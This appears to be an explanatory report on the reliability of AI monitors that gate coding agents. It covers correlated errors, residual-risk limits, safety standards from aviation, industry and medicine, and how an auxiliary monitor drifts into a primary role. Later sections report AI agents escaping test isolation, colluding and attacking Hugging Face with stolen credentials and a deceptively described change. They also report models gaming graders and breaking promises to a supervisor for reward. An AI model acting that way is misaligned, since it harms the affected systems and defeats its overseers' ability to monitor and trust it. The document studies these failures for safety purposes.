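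The probes' shared errors were harder to find than those in the models' answers. One way to find shared errors without an answer key is to ask about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the four datasets with such pairs, this check exposed only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors, because the probes often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent and so looks like a correct answer. Across all four datasets, the check exposed 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' answers, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. A company that replaced a text-based monitor with a probe might have fewer joint failures but more trouble finding the ones that remained.

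The models produced none of these claims. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, as a monitor usually does.

### Several judges, one source of evidence

Even models with very different training will fail together if they rely on the same false information. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) describes three strong models that check a payment by reading the same invoice email. An attacker who forges the email can fool all three, so Zanolini counts them as one monitor.

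Missing evidence causes the same problem. Suppose three models judge the command to delete remote branches, and each receives only the user's request and the command. None can tell whether a branch holds a colleague's unfinished work, so three approvals are no better evidence on that question than one. Asking the server which branches contain work that exists nowhere else would help more than adding a fourth model. Claude Code's check for unsaved changes adds this kind of evidence.

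*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. Independent judges and fresh checks of the environment were the two kinds of control that could reach the most errors.

Giving a monitor more evidence can also make it less independent. If the agent and the monitor read the same web page and it contains planted instructions, those instructions may mislead both. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier for this reason. A separate query to a trusted source, such as the project's own server, can supply the missing facts without showing the monitor everything the agent has read.

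### Fresh contexts and different model families

Two possible remedies are easy to apply. The monitor can judge in a fresh context, or it can be a model from a different family than the actor. A fresh context is effective against self-attribution bias. In the patch test, the score of 0.99 came from the same monitor judging its own patches in a fresh context.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the actor can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had coding models review finished implementations without knowing who wrote them, and the reviewers were right only 53% of the time. Outside information was more useful. In a related experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. Telling the agent that hidden tests had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code raised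 the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found less benefit from a fresh context than Khullar and colleagues did. Song added 150 errors to code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, then had the model review them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model hadn't made those errors itself, and self-attribution bias is weakest for other authors' mistakes.

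The evidence for using a monitor from a different model family is mixed. Lu and colleagues got the largest gains from cross-family checking when models judged one another's solutions. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, using two families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly. The results may differ because neither model wrote the claims in Gorbett and colleagues' study. A model from another family may be more useful for judging work that the actor produced than for judging such claims.

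The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

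A reviewer's independence is also hard to separate from its skill. In a second experiment with the same 150 planted errors, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over the Claude pair may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two model families.

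It also matters which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-5.5) revised their own and each other's code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |

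Claude wrote better code than Codex, so its drafts had fewer errors to fix and more working code that a reviewer could break. Codex's review made Claude's code significantly worse. A company that always chose a reviewer from another model family would have improved Codex's code but damaged Claude's.

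## When a monitor must meet the stricter standard

Auto mode's classifier reduces risk for someone who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks. That person might then argue that the classifier makes it acceptable to give the agent access to a live customer database. This second claim needs different evidence. A monitor reduces risk if it improves on the baseline, but it makes the actor acceptable only if the harm that still gets through stays below some limit, however bad the baseline was.

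Anthropic's tests mostly support the first claim, because they compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. A gate can easily do better than that user and still let through more harm than is acceptable for a customer database. Anthropic advises keeping a person to review high-stakes changes to live systems, which suggests that it doesn't make the second claim for such work.

### A limit on remaining risk

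Let T be the largest share of an agent's actions that may be harmful once the monitor has done its work. With π as the share of harmful actions the agent attempts and m as the monitor's miss rate on them, the arrangement is acceptable if π·m ≤ T, or

m ≤ T / π

Suppose an organisation tolerates one harmful action per million actions, and its agent attempts one per thousand. The monitor may then miss at most one in a thousand of those attempts. A monitor that misses 17% blocks 83% of the harmful actions but still lets through 170 per million, which is 170 times the limit. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the limit allows one harmful action about every three years. This monitor would let one through about every six days, compared with one a day without a monitor.

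| Harmful actions the agent attempts, per million | Highest acceptable miss rate | Harmful actions left by a gate that misses 17%, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 170 |
| 100 | 1% | 17 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.85 |

A better agent makes the second claim easier to support and the first one harder. In the last row, the 17% gate brings the agent under the limit. But suppose each harmful action causes a loss of 1,000 units, each false alarm causes a loss of 5, and the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in the earlier worked example. Over a million actions, the loss would be 5,000 units without the gate and about 21,000 with it, nearly all from false alarms. Only an organisation that treats the limit as binding regardless of such losses would want that gate. In the first row, the gate prevents a great deal of harm but leaves the agent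 far above the limit, so neither claim implies the other.

The miss rate here has to come from tests on this agent's own mistakes. Three monitors that each miss 10% of mistakes have a combined miss rate of one in a thousand only if they fail independently, so adding monitors is not an easy way to reach that rate.

A limit per action also doesn't cap the total number of harmful actions. If a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, one harmful action per million comes to ten a day. A company that cares about the total has to set the limit per day or per year and calculate the miss rate from that. It will probably want several limits, because wiping a live database and deleting a stale branch shouldn't count equally.

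### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have long dealt with a version of the second claim. To certify flight software, they normally have to show before flight that each component meets its specification. Nobody can do this well for a neural network. Under run-time assurance, the network may still fly the aircraft, as long as a trusted monitor watches it and can switch control to a trusted backup.

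The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller, and a verified module that switches between them. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its complex main controller gets the best performance, while a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

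ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard better known as F3269, sets out the arrangement for drones. ASTM is an international standards organisation. The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function, and it surrounds that part with four trusted ones:

- an input manager, which checks sensor data before the other parts use it
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour
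- a switch, which passes on commands from only one source at a time
- one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft in a safe state or return it to one

Suppose a learned autopilot is flying a drone towards a hillside. The designers have set bounds that the drone must never cross and a trigger threshold that it reaches earlier, while there is still time to react. When the drone reaches the threshold, the monitor activates the switch that disconnects the autopilot, and the recovery function pulls the drone up. Control can then return to the autopilot. This protects the drone only when the monitor can detect the problem early enough for a recovery function to fix it.

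ASTM sets no single reliability figure for the trusted parts. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how much assurance they need. Ancel et al. (2022), who worked on safety services for small drones, give the general principle that the monitor should be simpler than the system it watches and less likely to fail.

Run-time assurance relies on a simple monitor. A language model watching another language model breaks this principle, most obviously when both are Sonnet 5. The deny rules in Claude Code are closer to what aviation engineers mean by a trusted monitor, because a rule that forbids a particular command works the same way every time. But a deny rule can't be used to judge whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server. Sensors can measure an aircraft's distance from a hillside, whereas what a user authorised depends on what the user meant. A simple monitor may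 therefore not exist for much of what auto mode has to judge.

Blocking a command is also a weaker fallback than a recovery function. Blocking works for a deletion because the files stay where they are. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. For such work, the gate would need a tested way to restore the old database as well as the ability to block commands.

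A monitor that is truly simple brings large benefits. One that ASTM lists is that a manufacturer can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is possible because the monitor can judge the aircraft's position and speed, and a hillside is equally dangerous whichever autopilot is flying. But when a monitor judges a model's answers, its performance depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues' checkers caught far fewer of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's, so an organisation that relies on such a monitor has to test it again whenever the agent changes.

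Engineers disagree about how much of the system they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one approach, which requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Another approach makes no assumptions about the backup controller and checks its plans during the flight, so that the aircraft can always return to the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that this can work in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

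The coding equivalent would be a backup plan that software can check. For example, before a risky migration, ordinary code could confirm that a recent copy of the database exists and restores correctly. The agent could write the restore script itself, since the test would show whether it works. We would then rely on the test rather than the model, and the test is much easier to verify. This only helps with harm that restoring a copy can undo, which doesn't include leaked passwords.

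### Failure rates in industrial safety standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, expresses the second claim in numbers. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1, the least demanding, to 4. Each level has two measures, and which one applies depends on how often the safety function has to act.

| Level | Functions that act at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
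|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

A valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high may sit idle for years. If it jams, nobody is harmed until the valve is needed, so the accident rate is how often the pressure gets too high multiplied by the chance that the valve fails. Electronic steering runs continuously, and its failure can cause an accident immediately, without another part failing first, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour.

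The two columns roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year. If the valve fails 1% of the time and the pressure rises once a year, the accident rate is 0.01 a year, or about one per million hours. If the pressure rises every day, the same valve would allow more than three accidents a year, although its chance of failing when needed is still 1%.

A monitor resembles the valve and an actor resembles the steering. But harmful actions may reach a gate far more often than high pressure reaches a valve. The agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, attempts one harmful action a day, so a gate that misses 17% would let through about 62 a year. Even if the agent attempted only one harmful action a year, a 17% miss rate would fall short of SIL 1, which allows at most 10%.

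This comparison is only an analogy. The numerical targets mainly address random hardware faults. The standard addresses software errors through requirements on how engineers specify, write and test the program, so a low miss rate on a test set wouldn't qualify a language model for a safety integrity level (SIL).

IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical plants and refineries, covers a situation closer to auto mode. A plant has an ordinary control system that keeps temperatures and flows where the operators want them. The same kind of system can also catch some dangerous conditions, for example by closing a feed valve when a tank is nearly full. Engineers may count this as a layer of protection, but unless the system was built to the safety standard, they may claim that it reduces the risk by at most a factor of 10. In effect, they must assume that it fails at least one time in ten, even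 if its record looks better.

The standard also limits how many such layers engineers can claim this credit for. If an ordinary control system caused the dangerous condition, they can count only one, and that layer must be sufficiently independent of the system that failed. If something else caused the condition, they can count two.

Suppose a company applied the same cap to language-model monitors, crediting each with at most a tenfold reduction in harmful actions. If an agent attempted 1,000 harmful actions per million, the company would have to assume that at least 100 would get past one monitor and at least 10 would get past two. To meet a limit of one per million, it would have to improve the agent, restrict what it can reach or find a more trustworthy check. The evidence on language models doesn't show that tenfold is the right cap. Auto mode's classifier wouldn't even reach it, since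 a 17% miss rate means a reduction by a factor of about 6. But the cap lets people use a partly trusted monitor without allowing good test results to justify unlimited trust in it.

### Influence and consequence in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a way to decide how strict a test should be before anyone sets its numerical thresholds. It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA's page on *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft.

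The company first states the question the model will help answer, then the model's exact role, including what other evidence will be used to answer it. It then assesses the model's risk by combining model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Higher-risk models need stricter acceptance criteria and fuller documentation.

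The FDA guidance gives two hypothetical cases. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk, so that they can go home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone would determine who goes home. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby. The FDA rates the model risk as high.

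Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. A model would check the fill level of every vial from images. The consequence of a wrong decision is again high, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. That second check makes the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

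The consequence factor depends only on the decision, not on how the model is used. The cases differ only in influence, which falls when another check can catch the model's mistakes. This fits the contrast between a gate and an offline monitor. A gate has high influence when nothing else can stop a deletion it approves. If a person also reads every command before it runs, the gate's influence depends on how carefully that person reads.

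The Drug B example overstates the protection that sampling provides. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50 of them. If a fault underfills a tenth of the vials, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 10 vials are underfilled, the sample has about a 5% chance of including any. The model is nearly the only protection against scattered errors like these, so its influence is much higher than its rating. Similarly, someone who reads a random 1% of an agent's sessions would probably notice constant misbehavior but miss the one session in which the agent deleted a database.

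The Drug A case resembles a change from manual approval to auto mode, because the model decides who can go without a safeguard that everyone used to have. The company would need to know how many high-risk participants the model sends home. The number of low-risk participants spared a night in hospital also matters, but it would not make up for a miss rate above what the trial can tolerate.

### Software that assists a reader and software that diagnoses alone

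Researchers who test medical imaging software already use different endpoints for the two roles. *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) tested software that assists radiologists. Fourteen radiologists read the same 240 mammograms with and without the software, and the main endpoint was the change in their accuracy. Their average AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. They detected 86% of cancers with the software and 83% without it, and took about the same time per case.

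In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested software that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff at ordinary clinics photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor interprets the images first. The trial enrolled 900 people and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. The researchers' targets, set in advance, were to detect the disease in 85% of patients who had it and to clear 82.5% of those who did not. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

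The mammography study measures how much a program adds to what radiologists already find. A program could do well in it by spotting only the cancers that radiologists tend to miss, even if it failed to detect the obvious ones. The same program would fail a test like the eye trial, where nobody else would catch the obvious cases. Conversely, a program that detects 87% of disease adds nothing for a reader who already finds those same patients.

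The eye trial also reported that the software could produce a result for 96.1% of patients. A radiologist can still read the image when assistive software gives no answer, but when software works alone, a missing answer leaves the patient without a diagnosis unless the clinic has arranged an alternative. A gate that returns no judgment on a command poses the same problem.

The software did not need near-perfect detection to work alone. It missed about 13% of patients with the disease, close to the 17% of overeager actions that auto mode's classifier missed. But the eye disease usually develops slowly, and patients who test negative are due for another test in a year, whereas there is no second chance to stop a database from being deleted. A test for a primary role is strict because the limit is set in advance and the software itself must meet it, but the right limit still depends on how much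 harm a miss would do.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several of these rules, and the changes have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or education, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and on 2 August 2028 for the second.

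Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the first group. The Omnibus left its conditions alone. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) sets out the four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already done
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
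- preparing for an assessment

The law firm Freshfields gives sorting documents into set categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. A company that uses it must document its reasoning and register the system.

An example in the Act's preamble shows how a model's classification can depend on its role. A model that marks students' exams is high-risk, but one that checks a teacher's past marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern may be exempt. The same model could do both jobs. In the second, the teacher has already decided the marks, and another person has to review any discrepancy before it changes a student's mark.

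The two conditions that mention completed human work don't fit a gate that checks another AI system, because no person has done any work for it to check. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several AI systems as one if they jointly influence a decision about someone, and extends this to agents that coordinate their actions. Under the draft, a company couldn't classify its hiring agent as high-risk but exempt the monitor in the same pipeline if the monitor's output materially affects who gets the job. Adding a person wouldn't by itself change the classification, because the degree of human involvement matters only as evidence that the model's task is preparatory, procedural or limited to improving finished work.

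The rules for safety components are much stricter. The amended definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and any component whose failure would endanger them. A safety component of a product is high-risk if the product falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party safety assessment. Article 6(3) can't exempt it, since the exemption applies only to systems that are high-risk because of their use.

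In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on someone counts as a safety component, while software that predicts where passengers are waiting, to save them time, normally doesn't. The waiting-time software would also count if an error in it could make the lift move while the doors were open, regardless of what the manufacturer built it for.

Auto mode's classifier would usually not be high-risk, because an ordinary coding agent isn't one of the regulated products and general software work isn't one of the listed uses. It could become high-risk if a water company used it as a safety component in running its supply, which is a listed use.

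### Whether strict rules discourage useful monitors

Strict rules could do harm if they keep imperfect monitors out of use. A rule that allowed only monitors that meet the one-per-million limit would prohibit a gate with a 17% miss rate, and the gate's users might go back to having no check.

The EU's treatment of safety components creates a similar incentive. Suppose a lift already has an approved door sensor, and the manufacturer considers adding a camera and a model that recognises a child's hand near the door. If the model fails, the old sensor still works and the lift is as safe as before. But because the model is meant to prevent injury, it counts as a safety component, and the manufacturer must meet the high-risk duties if it adds the model. It can avoid those duties by leaving the model out. The European Parliament and Council changed the definition partly because the old one risked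 classifying too many systems as high-risk, but the incentive remains because the new definition still covers every component with a protective purpose.

The standard a monitor must meet should depend on what the company claims for it. A company that claims only that its monitor reduces harm should have to show an improvement over a stated baseline. If it claims that the monitor makes an agent safe enough to work unsupervised on a live database, it should have to show that the remaining harm is below the limit. Failing the second test is a reason to keep the agent away from the database, but not to remove the monitor. IEC 61511 already takes a similar approach, allowing engineers to use an ordinary control system for protection as long as they don't claim too much for it.

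But companies choose their own claims about their monitors, and users may rely on a monitor for more than its maker promised. The students in Skitka's flight simulator relied on their automated aid even though they knew it could fail. A modest claim in the documentation may do little to stop people from dropping their other checks.

Setting the standard by how much people actually rely on the monitor would be safer. The FDA's idea of model influence comes close, because influence depends on what other evidence informs the decision. Under the EU rules, the provider determines a component's intended purpose, which encourages companies to describe a protective feature as a convenience. But a component whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component however the provider describes it. For a coding agent, reliance would be fairly easy to detect. A company could check whether anyone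 turned off manual approval, gave the agent new permissions or stopped reviewing its sessions because the monitor was there.

A limit on remaining harm should also apply to the human check that a monitor replaces. Suppose again that an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions per million. At the rates in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, manual approval would let through about 860 of them and the classifier about 110. Both are far above one per million, so an organisation with that limit couldn't meet it by going back to manual approval.

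## How an auxiliary model becomes the primary one without a new evaluation

A company may accept a monitor because people still review the agent's work, and find a year later that nobody does. The monitor and its test score haven't changed, but now nothing else catches what it misses.

A model has an auxiliary role when another check or decision-maker comes after it, and a primary role when the outcome depends on its output. Promotion is a move from an auxiliary to a primary role, even if nobody decided to make it.

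Let m be the monitor's miss rate, and let h be the share of its misses that also get past whatever stands behind it. With π as the share of harmful actions the agent attempts, the share of all actions that do harm is

π·m·h

Suppose a gate misses 17% of harmful actions, and a person who reads the approved commands before they run catches four out of five of those misses. Then h, the share of misses the person doesn't catch, is 0.2, and 3.4 of every 100 harmful actions get through. If the person stops reading, h rises to 1 and 17 get through, five times as many, even though the gate hasn't changed. In the terms of the FDA's draft guidance, the model's influence on the decision has grown.

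A test of the gate and the reviewer together wouldn't predict this, because it doesn't show how much the result depends on the reviewer. The two would also let through 3.4% of harmful actions if the gate missed 68% of them and the reviewer caught 95% of those. Without the reviewer, twenty times as many harmful actions would then get through.

### Routes to promotion

Each route to promotion breaks a different assumption in the original evaluation.

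| Route | Assumption that stops holding |
|---|---|
| Someone removes another check | A second check catches some of the model's misses |
| The model gains the power to block or act | A wrong verdict only wastes a reader's time |
| The volume outgrows human reading | People read everything the model flags |
| Reviewers stop reading | Reviewers are as attentive as they were during the test |
| Use spreads to new products or users | Actions, harms and users resemble those in the test |
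| A grader built for measurement becomes a training reward | The actor hasn't adapted to the grader |

Removing a check usually takes a decision, which gives someone a chance to ask for a new test. Giving a model new powers can look like a small technical change, so it may not prompt the same question. Suppose an offline monitor flags 5% of harmless sessions, the rate that METR thought its researchers could handle. If a developer lets the same monitor end any session it flags, the work in one of every twenty harmless sessions is lost. The false-alarm rate is unchanged, but METR chose it based on how much time its researchers had to read flagged sessions, which has nothing to do with the harm of losing a session's work.

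The number of flagged sessions can outgrow what people can read without anyone deciding that it should. A team that can read 50 sessions a day reads every flagged session when the monitor flags 50, but only a quarter of them when it flags 200, and the other 150 flags have no effect. Reviewers' attention can also decline without anyone noticing. A test covering only the first few minutes would have put the catch rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers at about three times what it was late in long sessions.

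The routes also reinforce one another. More sessions produce more alarms, which tire the reviewers. A manager who notices that the reviewers approve nearly everything may then conclude that the monitor can decide alone.

### Auto mode from March to October 2026

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. Isolation limits the damage if the classifier wrongly approves a deletion, because the agent can destroy only what is inside the environment. The classifier was therefore an auxiliary check for users who followed the advice, but the primary one from the first day for those who ran auto mode on their ordinary machines. Even there, it replaced no check if the user would otherwise have skipped permissions.

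The evaluation that Anthropic published in March fitted that audience, because it judged the classifier mainly as an improvement on skipping permissions.

On 10 July, Anthropic made auto mode generally available in Claude Code as an option that users had to select. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. For people who had left manual approval on, this moved the classifier into the primary role, because it took over decisions they had been making. Anthropic treated the change that way and, a week beforehand, published new tests with a new baseline, the average user clicking through prompts. For Enterprise customers, auto mode remained optional for the time being so that their administrators could review the change.

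In an update of 22 October, Anthropic then announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic said it had used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but described the published data as "specifically for Claude Code".

| Step in 2026 | What changed | Published evaluation for the new role |
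|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview, with advice to isolate it | Yes, for users who would skip permissions |
| 10 July | Optional for all Claude Code users | No new figures with the announcement |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on three plans | Yes, against average manual approval |
| Late October | Default in most Claude apps on those plans | No figures for those apps with the announcement |

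Anthropic may well have tested the check in the other apps without publishing the results. The Claude Code figures are a weak substitute for those results, because much of what they measure is particular to programming. In the March design, the classifier trusted only the agent's working code repository by default, and its rules covered actions such as overwriting a project's history or releasing software to live systems. An agent in an everyday app might instead email a draft contract to the wrong client, which version control can't undo. The classifier may also misread consent more often, because people may express it differently when they ask for help with correspondence.

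The human baseline may also differ. The people in Yan's experiment, who came from outside the software industry, were much more alert than Anthropic's testers. If users of the other apps resemble them, the classifier must outperform a much stronger human check in those apps than it did in Claude Code.

The August announcement repeats Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If users remember to do this, the classifier stays in an auxiliary role for the most dangerous work. A permission rule that requires a prompt for every release command is more dependable than memory because it involves the user each time.

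### Too many transcripts to read

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

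Besides the 1,300 or so transcripts, they had a dump of about 1.2 million message-board entries. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At a million tokens each, the transcripts would take 65,000 hours to read, or more than thirty working years.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They searched for patterns, often by managing layers of other agents, and picked out a few passages for the investigators to inspect. The investigators tried to check this work, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the passages were hard to interpret without the surrounding record. Wijk and colleagues write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

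The model became the primary one because there was too much material for people to review. A person who reads the flagged records can overrule the model, but here people could only sample its conclusions, and much of what they believed about the incident came from its summaries.

Wijk and colleagues call the analysis agents "often-unreliable". One of them left a large amount of data out of an early figure. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't say explicitly that this was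 deceptive.

The reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and they doubted they would have noticed if it had. They had no access to the other model, which had powered the rest of the agents.

Wijk and colleagues could check some steps independently. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, only three had an author in the first set of about 285 transcripts, so that set was clearly incomplete. OpenAI later supplied a much larger one. The investigators also tested their method for reconstructing when events happened against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. They had no known answers for checking whether a summary fairly described an agent's motives, which is where they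 most suspected bias.

Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that a similar investigation without the agents would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Delegation was probably better than reading a handful of transcripts, and they disclosed it as a limitation, so readers can discount the findings that rest on it. A company that reviews its agents' daily sessions in the same way might never record when its staff stopped reading them.

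### Graders that become rewards

A grader that only measures how often agents misbehave has no effect on the agents. If a developer later uses its scores in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs that score well, the grader's mistakes affect how the trained agent behaves.

A hypothetical example shows how this changes the miss rate. Suppose that of every 100 outputs, 70 are good, 28 are bad in ways the grader catches, and 2 are bad in ways it misses. The grader catches 93% of the bad outputs. If training then eliminates everything the grader rejects and leaves the rest in proportion, about 97% of the remaining outputs are good, up from 70%. But the grader catches none of the other 3%, because training has removed every kind of failure it could recognise. Its miss rate has risen from 7% to 100%, and it would report no failures. If the undetected kind of failure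 takes less effort than good work, further training may make it more common.

The actor in this example has no information about the grader. A capable model may also infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in OpenAI's o3. It used versions saved at different points (checkpoints) in a training run that aimed at greater capability and included no safety training.

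A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. To tell these motives apart, the researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

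| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also leaned further towards the grader's supposed preferences on minor style choices, such as double quotation marks, over those of users or developers. Later training made little difference when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader.

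These beliefs came from training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may treat it as a test. In one transcript, a model identified the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

Versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

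Højmark and colleagues also count a deployed monitor as a grader. If a company rewards its next agent for passing the monitor that will later watch it, the agent may learn what that monitor looks for. Recall measured on older agents' records would then overstate the monitor's recall on the new agent. A new test couldn't reveal the problem if it used the same monitor to decide which actions were harmful. The company would need judgements from people or from a grader that had never supplied a reward.

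The results show that this kind of training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, and a grader's original evaluation would not have measured that sensitivity. They don't establish that released agents break promises at these rates, because the checkpoints lacked safety training, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and o3 is much older than today's agents.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

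The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) attributes the accidents partly to a change in what the software had to do.

The earlier Therac-20 had a computer for convenience but could run without it. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks physically prevented unsafe settings. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for these functions and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. It also reused some of the older machines' software.

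The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The error injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the interlocks limited its consequences, and nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents. In the formula's terms, h had been close to zero, so the safety record, which reflected the software and the interlocks together, did not reveal a serious software fault. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, so software that has been safe in one machine may be dangerous in another.

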